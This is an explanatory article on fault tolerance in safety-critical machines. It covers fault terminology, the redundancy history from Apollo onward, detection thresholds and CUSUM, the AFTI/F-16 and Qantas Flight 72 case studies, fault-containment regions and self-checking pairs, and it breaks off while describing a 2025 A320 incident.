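# Fault tolerance in autonomous machines: detecting and containing component failures

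## Faults, errors and failures: the basic idea and its history

Fault tolerance is the practice of designing a machine to keep working correctly, or at least stay safe, after some of its parts have broken. Engineers apply it to aircraft, spacecraft, robots and driverless cars, where a computer moves something heavy or fast and a wrong movement can kill people. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken part or a design mistake. An error is a wrong state inside the system. A failure is wrong service that a user can see from outside.

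### One fault followed through

An airliner's computer might steer the rudder partly from a sensor that measures yaw rate, the speed at which the nose swings left or right. If a solder joint on the sensor's circuit board has a hairline crack, that crack is the fault. It may be dormant for months, meaning that it has no effect, because current flows and the reading is right as long as the two halves of the joint touch. Then vibration parts them. The sensor's output sticks at a value that corresponds to a steady swing to the left, and the computer stores that value as the current yaw rate. The stored value is the error. The computer uses it to calculate a rudder deflection to stop a swing that is not happening, and the resulting failure is that the aircraft, which had been flying straight, turns right.

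Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, sort such events into four levels: a broken connection in the hardware, a signal stuck at one or zero, an incorrect value in the data, and unacceptable behaviour of the whole system, such as a control surface moving to the end of its travel. The remedy depends on the level. A technician repairs the broken connection, while software can replace the incorrect value or switch to another sensor without that repair.

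Whether something is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The stuck output is a failure to the company that makes the sensor, but a fault to the designer of the flight computer that receives it. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, describe a repeating chain in which a fault leads to an error, the error leads to a failure, and the failure of a part is a fault in the larger system that contains it. They also concede that the word "fault" is partly a convention for where to stop tracing causes. A repair shop stops at the cracked joint, while a physicist would ask why the solder cracked.

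The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any step. Many errors have no visible effect because the computer overwrites the incorrect value before using it, or never needs it. An error is latent between the activation of the fault and its visible effect. In *Critical System Properties*, Rushby (1994) says that a fault-tolerant system has to find latent errors and correct them before they affect the service. He adds that it should do so quickly, because a latent error that poses little danger by itself may still leave the system much more vulnerable to a second fault.

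A system can fail its users even when no part breaks and it meets its written specification, if the specification described the job badly. This problem is most serious for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Terms also vary between documents. In *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), early guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the safety of aircraft systems, an "error" is a mistake in specification, design, production or maintenance. Avižienis and colleagues would class such a mistake as a human-made fault.

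### Preventing, absorbing and tolerating

Engineers have three broad ways to keep a machine out of trouble, and most machines combine them.

Fault prevention aims to stop faults from arising through quality control in the factory, strict design rules, shielding against radiation, and training for maintenance staff. For the rudder sensor, it means better solder and an inspection that finds the crack before delivery.

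Disturbance rejection deals with outside influences, such as wind or sensor noise, that a healthy machine should be able to handle. In an aircraft, a feedback controller measures how far the aircraft has strayed from its intended motion and commands a correction. When a gust swings the nose, the sensor detects the swing and the rudder opposes it, with every part working correctly. Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs such controllers to work across a range of disturbances and of inaccuracies in the designer's model of the aircraft.

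The same loop turns harmful when the sensor is at fault. The controller opposes a swing that exists only in the data, and since the reading is stuck, no amount of rudder changes it. Many controllers add up the remaining deviation over time, and these will push the rudder steadily further until it reaches its stop. Good disturbance rejection therefore gives no assurance against a broken sensor. The FAA's current guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), treats the two matters separately. Under one paragraph of the rule, manufacturers show that equipment works properly in reasonably expected conditions, including turbulence, lightning and precipitation. Under another, they show what happens when equipment fails. The safety calculations consider both together, because a part may fail in bad weather. For these calculations, the FAA accepts a probability of 1 in 100,000 per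 flight hour for the most severe gusts that the design has to withstand.

Fault tolerance starts from the assumption that some faults will occur despite efforts to prevent them. The FAA asks designers to assume that any single element, component or connection may fail during any one flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. This shifts attention from causes to symptoms. Nobody can list every way in which a yaw-rate sensor might go wrong. A joint can crack, a connector can corrode, or a cosmic ray can change a stored bit. But in each case, the reading that the flight computer should receive is missing, late or wrong. A check at that point covers many causes at once, including some that the designer never thought of, and a barrier behind it keeps the bad value from going further.

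The crack itself remains after the machine isolates the faulty part. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell describe isolation as making the fault dormant again. Removing the fault requires maintenance by someone or something outside the machine. An airliner can be repaired after landing, but a deep-space probe has to keep operating with every hardware fault it acquires. Fault tolerance also works only for the kinds of fault that the designers assumed, and the added checks and switches can themselves break. Coverage is the probability that the machine handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has occurred.

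### Kinds of fault, and ways to fail

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, which would give 256 combinations, but they consider only 31 of these likely. Two of the viewpoints matter most in design.

Faults can be permanent, like a burnt-out chip, or transient. A cosmic ray or an electrical surge may disturb a circuit for an instant, corrupting the data in its memory but leaving the hardware undamaged. Rushby reports experimental data in which transient faults are many times more common than permanent ones. Discarding a computer after every transient fault would be wasteful, so designers often let the machine restore the data and try again, and treat the hardware as broken only if the error comes back. A cracked joint is harder to classify, because it can open and close with vibration and pass every test on the ground.

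The other distinction is between physical faults and design faults. Physical faults arise in individual hardware components, and two identical computers will seldom suffer the same one at the same moment unless something external affects both. A design fault, such as a programming mistake, is present in every copy from the start. Hitt and Mulcare consider design faults the harder problem, because engineers can often predict how a component will break but not what mistakes they have unknowingly made. Their example is a widely used microprocessor that got some calculations wrong although nothing in it had broken. An identical spare would have given the same wrong results.

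Other terms describe what a system does after a fault. A fail-silent component gives either correct output or none. A silent sensor is much easier to deal with than one that sends plausible but wrong data, because the receiver can easily tell that data is missing and switch to another source. A fail-safe system may stop doing its job if the consequences are minor. (The FAA uses "fail-safe design" more broadly, for the whole approach of assuming that parts will fail.) A fail-operational system keeps delivering its full function after a stated number of faults. Designers also combine these terms. Rushby explains that a "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" system must remain fully operational after each of the first two failures and need only reach a safe state after the third.

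Whether a component can safely go silent depends on the system around it. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) gives the example of jet engine controllers, which usually need only be fail-safe, because the aircraft has another engine if one shuts down. In an automatic landing in fog, by contrast, the pilot abandons the automatic landing if the system can no longer survive a further fault when the aircraft reaches a set height, which is 100 feet in the worst visibility. If the landing continues, the system has to keep working for the few seconds until touchdown.

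### From Apollo to a theory

The idea of checking one calculation against another is older than electronics. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that "separate and independent computers" repeat the same computation, preferably by different methods. The first electronic computers, in the late 1940s and 1950s, used such unreliable parts that their builders had to duplicate or triplicate circuits. During the same period, John von Neumann and others worked out how redundancy could produce reliable logic from unreliable elements. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined this masking of faults with detection, diagnosis and recovery under the name "fault-tolerant systems".

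The Apollo programme used both fault tolerance and fault prevention on the same rocket. An IBM computer with threefold redundancy controlled the Saturn V launcher. The command module and the lunar module, where weight was tightly limited, each carried a single guidance computer. The guidance computer's designers relied on simplicity and quality control, and built all of its digital logic from one type of integrated circuit, a three-input NOR gate, which they could test and manufacture consistently. Hall (1972) counts 20 of these computers flown on missions and another 25 in storage or preparation, all under rules that required people to report and analyse every indication of failure. Jack Poundstone, one of the engineers, recalled the same policy and the failure-analysis laboratory it made necessary at the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *AGC Conference 3* (2001).

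According to Lala and Harper, the Apollo computers accumulated more than 100,000 hours of operation without a recorded permanent failure. *Achieving reliability*, a history of redundancy in American crewed spacecraft, describes how Apollo also had a backup with fewer capabilities. Preventing faults through high-quality parts is expensive. As microprocessors made spare computers lighter and cheaper, designers could accept somewhat less perfect parts and add more spares.

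By then, research had begun on computers that could run for long periods without repair. Kopetz and Bauer, in *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (2002), trace the study of dependable real-time computers back to STAR, the Self-Testing And Repairing computer of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Work on aircraft took a separate path, starting with Apollo hardware. NASA and the US Navy replaced the mechanical links between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces of an F-8 fighter with a surplus Apollo computer. The aircraft made 42 flights between 1971 and 1973, totaling 58 hours. Lala and Harper call this the first recorded use of digital fly-by-wire as an aircraft's primary means of control with no mechanical backup.

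In 1976 the project replaced the single computer with three identical, synchronised computers, called channels. The system compared their outputs bit by bit, so any difference indicated a fault. This works only if healthy computers start from identical inputs, so the engineers built a triplicated interface unit to give all three the same sensor values. They did so before there was a theory of exactly what was necessary. Engineers applied the project's lessons to the Space Shuttle's computers.

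Other designers of the 1970s were less careful. Lala and Harper recall that it was "all too easy" to build a redundant system that failed more often than a single computer. Three computers break about three times as often as one, so if a fault in any of them can spread to the others, tripling the hardware roughly triples the rate of total failure. Engineers had tended to equate redundancy with fault tolerance and to overlook how faults spread and how copies stay in step. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport and colleagues supplied a theoretical foundation with the Byzantine Generals Problem, which concerns agreement among computers when some of them may behave arbitrarily and send different messages to different receivers. The research computers SIFT and FTMP were early designs that met its requirements. By 1994, Lala and Harper reported that failures of several copies from one cause had replaced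 independent hardware faults as the main cause of failure in a correctly designed machine of this type.

### One in a billion, and tens of milliseconds

The reliability such a machine needs depends on what its failure would do. The FAA requires worse outcomes to be less likely. A failure condition that significantly reduces safety margins may have an average probability of up to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is about 1 in 10 million for a condition that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one, which would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

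The last figure comes from a division. The International Federation of Airworthiness sets out the reasoning: the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Sharing the total equally gives each condition

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

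The figure of 100 conditions is a round assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, would have ten times the accident rate that the overall objective allows. In a fleet that flies 100 million hours in its lifetime, each condition at the limit would produce 0.1 expected accidents. This roughly fits the FAA's qualitative standard that the event should not occur in the life of all aircraft of one type. The FAA treats the number as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement, and a design in which a single failure is catastrophic remains unacceptable even if the calculated probability is within the limit.

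Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Apollo's record of 100,000 hours without a permanent failure shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 100,000 per hour. Lala and Harper conclude that the main evidence has to come from analytical models, simulations and proofs.

Time is the other constraint. Bank computers can take seconds over a transaction, and staff can find a wrong entry in an audit and reverse it. Flight and vehicle controls need a correct command every 10 to 100 milliseconds. An aerodynamically unstable fighter can begin to diverge from controlled flight after 40 to 100 milliseconds without one, and Lala and Harper give 20 to 50 milliseconds for advanced jet engines, which can otherwise blow up. Torres-Pomales (2015), in *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical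 Computer-Based Systems*, cites a maximum interruption of 50 milliseconds for a car with electronic steering and no mechanical link. At 30 metres per second, such a car travels 1.5 metres in that time. Slower functions leave time for a restart or a human operator to step in. Faster ones leave no time to stop the machine and diagnose the fault, so the design has to maintain correct commands first and leave the diagnosis for later.

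For the airliner's rudder, that means carrying three yaw-rate sensors and dividing the response into four tasks. The computer detects the fault by comparing the readings and looking for one that differs from the others by more than an allowed amount. It isolates the fault by excluding that sensor, while separate wiring and power supplies keep the damage from reaching the other two. It masks the fault by steering by the middle of the three readings, which keeps the stuck value away from the rudder even before any test has identified the faulty sensor. Masking without detection, however, would let sensors fail unnoticed until too few remained. The computer recovers by restarting a sensor that had only a transient fault, switching in a spare, or changing to a simpler way of steering that doesn't need yaw rate.

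## Detecting a fault with thresholds

The flight computer in the rudder example excludes a yaw-rate sensor whose reading differs from the others by more than an allowed amount. Choosing that amount is difficult because healthy sensors never agree exactly. If it is too small, the computer will exclude good sensors, and if it is too large, the computer can keep using a broken sensor to steer the aircraft. Designers also have to choose which values to compare and how long a difference must last before the machine acts on it.

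### What a machine can check about itself

A range check rejects physically impossible values. An airliner does not yaw at 100 degrees a second, so a reading of 100 indicates a fault. A rate check rejects a value that changes faster than the aircraft's motion could. Both checks need only one sensor and very little computing, but both miss wrong values that look reasonable. The sensor with the cracked joint, stuck reading a slow yaw to the left, passes the range check indefinitely, and the rate check can catch it only when its reading jumps.

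A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that detects when a computer has stopped. It runs down towards zero, and the software resets it once in every control cycle. If the cycle takes 20 milliseconds and the watchdog allows 50, a program that hangs will miss its reset, and the watchdog will restart the processor or disconnect its outputs. Designers usually give the watchdog its own clock, since a fault in a shared clock could stop both. Some watchdogs also react to a reset that comes too early, which catches a program that has skipped part of its work. Watchdogs don't check the program's results, so they won't detect wrong output if the resets arrive on time.

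In a built-in test, the machine feeds a known input to one of its parts and checks the response. The AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter that the US Air Force, NASA and the Navy flew in 1982 and 1983, ran such a test for about two and a half minutes before each flight. Mackall (1983), in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience*, reports that the test found two hardware faults during the programme, a failed flap actuator and memory chips that responded too slowly in the cold. It also raised several false alarms, probably because of electromagnetic interference. A test on the ground can't find a fault that begins after takeoff, and any built-in test finds only the kinds of fault its designers thought to look for.

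Duplicate sensors let the computer compare readings during flight. With two, it can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. A third usually settles the matter. (Synchronised computers with identical inputs can compare their outputs bit for bit, and need no tolerance.)

Analytical redundancy replaces the extra sensor with a calculation. In a steady, level turn without sideslip, an aircraft's yaw rate is approximately

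g sin φ ÷ V,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ the bank angle and V the speed. At a bank of 25 degrees and 120 metres per second, the result is about 2 degrees a second. A sensor stuck at 5 degrees a second is therefore wrong by 3, and the computer can find this out without a second yaw-rate sensor. However, the formula is only as good as its assumptions. In a gust or a sideslip, a healthy sensor will disagree with it too, and so will a healthy yaw-rate sensor when the speed reading is wrong.

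In each comparison the computer calculates a residual, the difference between the measured value and the expected one:

rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ.

The residual at sample t is the difference between the measurement yₜ and the value ŷₜ expected from the model or from another sensor. The usual rule is to declare a fault when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold T for N samples in a row. The time those samples take is called the confirmation time.

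### False alarms and missed faults

Suppose that a healthy sensor's residual is Gaussian noise, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The computer takes 50 samples a second and sets the threshold at 4σ in either direction. A healthy sample exceeds the threshold with a probability of 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 16,000. That sounds rare, but an hour contains 180,000 samples:

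180,000 × 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 11 false alarms per hour.

A computer that acted on single samples would discard a good sensor about every five minutes. Requiring three exceedances in a row reduces the rate enormously, provided that the samples are independent:

180,000 × (6.33 × 10⁻⁵)³ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or about 5 in 100 million hours.

The cost appears when the sensor develops a small, constant offset of 3σ. A sample now exceeds the threshold whenever noise adds another 1σ in the same direction, which has a probability q of 0.159. The average number of samples before three exceedances in a row is

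1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ ≈ 296,

which takes about 6 seconds. If the machine has only a tenth of a second to react, or five samples, the rule catches this fault about 1 per cent of the time. It catches an offset of 6σ in the same period about 98 per cent of the time. A missed-detection rate therefore means little without the size of the fault and the time allowed.

The false-alarm figure is fragile because it relies on cubing a probability, which is valid only for independent samples. Real noise often varies slowly, and vibration, turbulence and electrical filters can all make one sample resemble the next. Suppose each exceedance has an even chance of being followed by another. A correlation of about 0.95 between neighbouring samples would produce this, which at 50 samples a second means noise that drifts over roughly 0.4 seconds. There are still 11 exceedances an hour, but they now arrive in about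 six runs, and a quarter of those runs reach three samples. This gives 1.4 false alarms an hour, about 30 million times the rate for independent samples. Sampling faster doesn't help much, because samples that are closer together share more of their noise.

### Adding up small deviations

The three-in-a-row rule wastes information. A residual that hovers around 3σ for a whole second is overwhelming evidence of a fault, but the rule starts again from nothing each time a sample falls below 4σ. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

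Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ/σ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

The computer declares a fault when S exceeds a limit h. While the sensor is healthy, the allowance k pulls S down at each step, and the maximum keeps S from falling below zero. A lasting offset larger than kσ pushes S up steadily. A second total, using −rₜ, catches offsets in the other direction. The standard choice for k is half the offset the designer wants to catch, so k = 1.5 for an offset of 3σ.

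These are the results for the same sensor with independent noise. The CUSUM delays are close approximations, and its false-alarm rates are upper bounds.

| Rule | False alarms | Average delay, 3σ offset | Average delay, 1σ offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample beyond 4σ | 11 per hour | 0.13 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Three in a row beyond 4σ | 1 in 22 million hours | 6 seconds | 94 days |
| CUSUM, k = 1.5, h = 10 | 1 in 30 million hours | 0.14 seconds | 47 minutes |
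| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 30 | 1 in 30 million hours | 0.25 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The limit h sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms. With k = 1.5, raising h by one unit makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and adds only 13 milliseconds to the detection of a 3σ offset. This favorable trade-off depends on an accurate model of the healthy machine. If the turn formula is wrong by more than kσ for long enough, the error accumulates as a fault would and the test will raise a false alarm. Correlated noise also raises the false-alarm rate, as it does for the simpler rule.

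CUSUM suits offsets and slow drifts, but a fast oscillation can go undetected because the positive half of each cycle raises the total and the negative half lowers it again. Airbus met this problem in its control surfaces, where a faulty electronic part in the positioning loop can make a surface swing back and forth. Even a small swing can put heavy loads on the structure if its frequency is close to one at which the wing or tail naturally vibrates. The monitor that Philippe Goupil and other Airbus engineers developed for the A380 uses a model of the actuator to calculate where the surface should be, then subtracts this from the measured position to get a residual. It counts how often the residual alternately crosses a positive and a negative threshold. A steady offset does not alternate, so it adds nothing to the count. At two cycles a second, waiting for three full cycles takes 1.5 seconds.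 The structure has to withstand the oscillation until the monitor stops it, so detecting smaller swings earlier allows a lighter aircraft.

### Deadlines and operating modes

A correct detection is useless if it comes too late. The designer has to satisfy

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time until the fault becomes unrecoverable.

Lala and Harper noted that an unstable fighter can begin to diverge after 40 to 100 milliseconds without a correct command. At 50 samples a second, three samples span 40 milliseconds, so confirming a fault on three samples can use up all the available time. The designer can sample faster, confirm on fewer samples, or keep the suspect value away from the controls until the fault is confirmed or ruled out, for instance by using the middle of three readings or holding the last good one.

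One fixed threshold seldom suits a whole flight. If two healthy yaw-rate sensors report 20 milliseconds apart, their readings differ more when the yaw rate is changing faster. When it changes by 0.5 degrees per second every second, the readings differ by 0.01 degrees per second. In a brisk manoeuvre, where it changes by 10 degrees per second every second, they differ by 0.2 degrees per second. A threshold of 0.1 degrees per second would work in the first case but cause false alarms in the second. Designers therefore raise the threshold during fast manoeuvres or store a separate one for each operating mode.

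The harm a mistake can do changes as well. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on an Airbus A330 accident, gives an example. The aircraft's computers push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is so high that the wing may stall. Above 500 feet they acted at once, but below that height they waited until the angle had stayed high for 2 seconds, because a needless push near the ground could cause a crash.

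### The AFTI/F-16: disagreement without a fault

The AFTI/F-16 had three flight-control channels, each running on its own clock. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) reports that the developers believed synchronised channels would be more vulnerable to a single event such as a lightning strike. As a result of the separate clocks, healthy channels no longer gave identical outputs.

When the pilot moved the stick, each computer sampled the three stick sensors at a slightly different moment and averaged them, so the computers' averages differed a little. The control laws, the formulas that turn stick and sensor readings into commands for the control surfaces, magnified the difference. For example, if the stick travels its full range in 0.4 seconds, two computers reading it 16 milliseconds apart will differ by 4 per cent of full scale. A control law with a gain of four, meaning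 that it multiplies its input by four, will turn this into 16 per cent, which is above the monitor's threshold of 15 per cent. Three surface commands beyond the threshold in one computer were enough to fail the whole channel. Engineers found the problem in ground tests and reduced the gains, so the fault detector limited how strongly the aircraft could respond to its pilot.

The ground tests missed another interaction. Some control laws switched between submodes when, for example, the rudder pedal left its centre position, and each channel switched independently. The channels briefly used different formulas on nearly the same data, and the monitor treated the difference in their outputs as a fault. Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall (1984), in *Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test*, describe a flight in which each channel declared the other two failed although nothing had broken. The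 channels stopped communicating, and the pilot could neither tell what state the system was in nor reset it. The aircraft remained controllable. Widening the threshold would also have hidden real faults. The engineers instead made the channels vote on the switching conditions, so that all three changed submode together.

Over 118 flights, according to Mackall, the in-flight monitors detected one real fault, a wiring pin that had been pushed out of place. They also raised 15 false alarms and three alarms whose cause nobody found. The false alarms led the team to restrict the aircraft's speeds, altitudes and control modes until new software was ready, and some left it with less redundancy. One correction contained a coding error, which was found when the same false alarm returned. Testing was difficult because the timing between channels was random, so a test could pass one day and fail the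 next.

The AFTI/F-16 was an experimental aircraft with unusually complicated control laws, and Mackall reports no new anomalies of this kind in the later flights. The standard F-16's four channels were only loosely synchronised, however, and Lala and Harper write that its developers also struggled to find thresholds that avoided false alarms without missing real faults.

### Qantas Flight 72: a fault that fitted the gap

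On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. At 12:40:26 local time, one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, began to send intermittent wrong values. At 12:42:27 the computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed at 12:45:08, and the crew diverted to Learmonth. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Another 39 people received hospital treatment according to the ATSB report's summary, or 41 according to its injury table.

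To filter out wrong angle-of-attack values, the computers compared the three units every 40 milliseconds and rejected any unit that differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over 1 second. They normally steered by the average of units 1 and 2. As soon as either unit differed from the middle value by more than the threshold, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, to avoid flying on wrong data before the unit was rejected. A single brief spike would be over before the hold ended, and a unit with a lasting fault would be rejected 0.2 seconds before then.

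Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring, so the design forced the computers to take a fresh one when the hold ended. For that one sample they did not compare the new average with the third unit, and they suspended their usual limit on how fast the angle could change. A first spike shorter than 1 second, followed by another that was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, therefore passed straight through. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6, so the computers used

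(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26 degrees.

There was also a range check that would have switched off the stall protection if the angle was outside −10 to +30 degrees, but averaging had brought the wrong value inside those limits. The stall protection and a related high-speed correction together moved the elevators by 10 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second, but this had no effect until the computers' value came back down, about 1.8 seconds after the pitch-down began.

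This reconstruction depends partly on simulation because the unit sent 16 angle-of-attack values a second and the flight recorder kept only one. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement by assuming that the second spike continued for 0.4 seconds after the hold ended. Reproducing the second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

The accident also repeated the AFTI/F-16's problem on a small scale. Each A330 flight computer has a commanding half and a monitoring half, which are not synchronised. The two halves sampled the spikes at different moments and calculated different elevator positions, so the monitoring halves flagged their own computers as faulty. The second pitch-down set off more of these false alarms, which disabled the aircraft's automatic trim and, within about three seconds of the start of that pitch-down, put the aircraft into a reduced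 control mode. This mode has no stall protection, and in Airbus's simulation, losing that protection partway through the second pitch-down explained why the elevators moved less than in the first.

According to the ATSB, the faulty unit probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and none of its built-in tests checked for this error. The unit marked its inertial data as invalid but continued to send most of the wrong air data as valid.

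Airbus had introduced the hold to solve a different problem. During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on the same side of the aircraft were wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct one on the other side. The revised design passed its safety assessment. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few of them, and the supplier's list of possible faults did not include a unit that produced many. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would be very unlikely if spikes were rare and independent, but on Flight 72 a single fault produced dozens of them.

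The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had had one such accident in over 28 million flight hours. That rate is within the certification limit of one per 10 million hours for an event of this severity, but well above Airbus's own target of one per billion, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. Airbus redesigned the filter and reviewed how the computers handled the units' other measurements. It found several more weaknesses to repeated spikes, but none was significant, and all arose only when one of the three units was already out of use.

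## Isolating components so that faults do not spread

On Flight 72, one sensor unit sent wrong data over a working connection to undamaged flight computers, which moved the elevators in response. A short circuit in the same unit might instead have sent a damaging voltage down the cable. Designers need barriers against both, because a barrier that stops the voltage does not stop wrong data.

### Fault-containment regions

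A fault-containment region is a set of components that keeps working despite any fault outside it, and whose own faults cannot break hardware outside it. Lala and Harper list the physical requirements for such a region.

Each region needs its own power supply, because the failure of a shared one would stop everything it feeds. It also needs its own clock, the oscillator that paces a processor's steps. The channels still have to stay in step so that their outputs match bit for bit. At the Draper Laboratory, where Lala and Harper worked, each channel derives its working clock from a majority vote of several oscillators. An oscillator that stops or runs fast then affects only its own channel.

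Data has to pass between regions, and a wire that carries data can also carry a fault. Suppose one channel sends 5-volt signals to another, and a chafed cable connects the sending circuit to the aircraft's 28-volt supply. An ordinary input chip at the other end would burn out. Lala and Harper therefore ask for electrical isolation that survives a short to the highest voltage available in the region. This may be 5 or 28 volts DC or 115 volts AC, and more where strong radio signals can induce extra voltage in the wiring. Optical links are one solution, since no metal joins the two sides.

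This kind of isolation doesn't help if one fire or flood destroys two adjacent regions. Where physical damage is a threat, designers put the channels in different equipment bays of an aircraft, or on opposite sides of a bulkhead in an underwater vehicle.

Because of these requirements, the practical region is a whole computer, or channel, with its processor, memory and interfaces. To make every chip a region, a designer would have to give each one its own power supply and clock and isolate all its connections. A processor and its memory exchange data over dozens of connections, millions of times a second. The isolating parts would soon outnumber the parts they protected, and they can fail too. The drawback of the larger region is that one failed memory chip also puts a working processor out of service.

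Isolation also supports the reliability calculations. Suppose that each of three channels has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of breaking in any hour. If their faults are independent, the probability that two break in the same hour is about

3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

because there are three possible pairs. If one fault in a hundred also breaks a neighbouring channel, the probability of losing two becomes

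3 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁶,

or a hundred times higher. Engineers may multiply the probabilities as in the first line only if the boundaries between the channels hold.

### Barriers for data

A channel with corrupted memory can send a wrong elevator command through a fault-free optical link, at the right voltage and in the right format. Error containment aims to stop such values, largely by voting among redundant copies. Lala and Harper place votes at the sensor inputs, inside the computer and at its outputs.

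Behind the output vote, each channel has an interlock, a hardware switch that connects or disconnects that channel's outputs. Only a majority of the channels can change its position. If channel A of three sends wrong commands, B and C together disconnect it. A cannot reconnect itself or disconnect B, because one vote is not enough. Without the majority rule, a single faulty channel could shut down two healthy ones.

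However, the interlock depends on correct fault detection. On the AFTI/F-16 flight in which each channel declared the other two failed, every channel had two votes against it. A majority interlock with no exceptions would have disconnected all three healthy channels.

The interlock does not protect against faults in the cable from the computer to the actuator, so a typical actuator in such a system has several electrical or hydraulic inputs. A majority of them can drive it to the correct position even when one is stuck at its maximum.

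Many machines connect their computers through a bus, a shared cable on which only one computer can transmit at a time. A faulty computer can disable the bus by transmitting constantly, which blocks all other messages, even if every value it sends is correct. Engineers call this a "babbling idiot" failure. Separate power supplies and isolated interfaces don't prevent it, because the faulty computer is sending ordinary signals at the wrong time.

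The Time-Triggered Architecture, which grew out of a project that began in Berlin in 1979, uses a timetable to keep faults from spreading. Every computer on the bus, or node, has a fixed slot in a repeating schedule, and all nodes keep a common time. A separate device called a bus guardian holds the same timetable and cuts a node's connection to the bus outside that node's slot. Kopetz and Bauer write that engineers saw the need for an independent guardian when they deliberately injected faults into a prototype.

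The guardian has to be independent because if it used the node's clock, it would share the clock's faults. If the clock ran slow, the node would transmit late and the guardian would open the connection late. Kopetz and Bauer say a guardian should ideally have its own clock, power supply and method of synchronisation, and sit at a distance from the node. With two buses for redundancy, every node needs two guardians, which means three chips, three clocks and three power supplies at each site. That is expensive for a mass-market product, so the prototype put the node and its guardians on one piece of silicon. Kopetz and Bauer consider this sufficient for fail-safe operation. A car that steers or brakes electronically with no mechanical backup needs more, since it cannot stop steering or braking when a fault appears.

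A star layout needs fewer guardians because they sit in two central hubs, each connected to every node by a separate cable. Ten nodes need two guardians in a star, compared with 20 on a double bus. In either layout, a guardian that checks only timing will pass a wrong value that arrives in the correct slot.

### Self-checking pairs

A self-checking pair keeps wrong values from leaving the computer that produces them. Two processors perform the same calculation, and the computer disconnects its own outputs if the results differ. It doesn't have to identify the faulty processor, because disconnecting both makes the computer fail-silent.

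Airbus builds each flight-control computer in two halves. The command half reads the pilot's sidestick and the aircraft's sensors, calculates where a control surface should be, and drives the actuator to that position. The monitoring half, which has its own processor, memory and software, repeats the calculation and reads a separate sensor that measures the surface's actual position. The computer can then compare the two halves' commands with each other, and the expected position with the measured one.

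Because the computer's two halves are not synchronised, each comparison has a threshold and a confirmation time. If the difference stays above the threshold for longer than the confirmation time, the computer cuts its outputs. Its actuator then stops pushing the surface and only damps its movement, while a second actuator, controlled by another computer, takes over. On the A320, elevator aileron computer 2 (ELAC 2) normally moves the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if ELAC 2 fails. Computers of a different design back up both ELACs in case they share a design fault.

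A fault in either half stops the whole computer's output, so a pair stops working about twice as often as a single processor would. Comparing the halves also gives no protection against wrong data that both receive. On Flight 72, both halves of each computer received the same spikes and applied the same filter, so the comparison did not prevent the pitch-down.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

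On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and with the autopilot on, when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces US National Transportation Safety Board records. Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the aircraft pitched down for 4 to 5 seconds, probably during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), before the autopilot corrected it.

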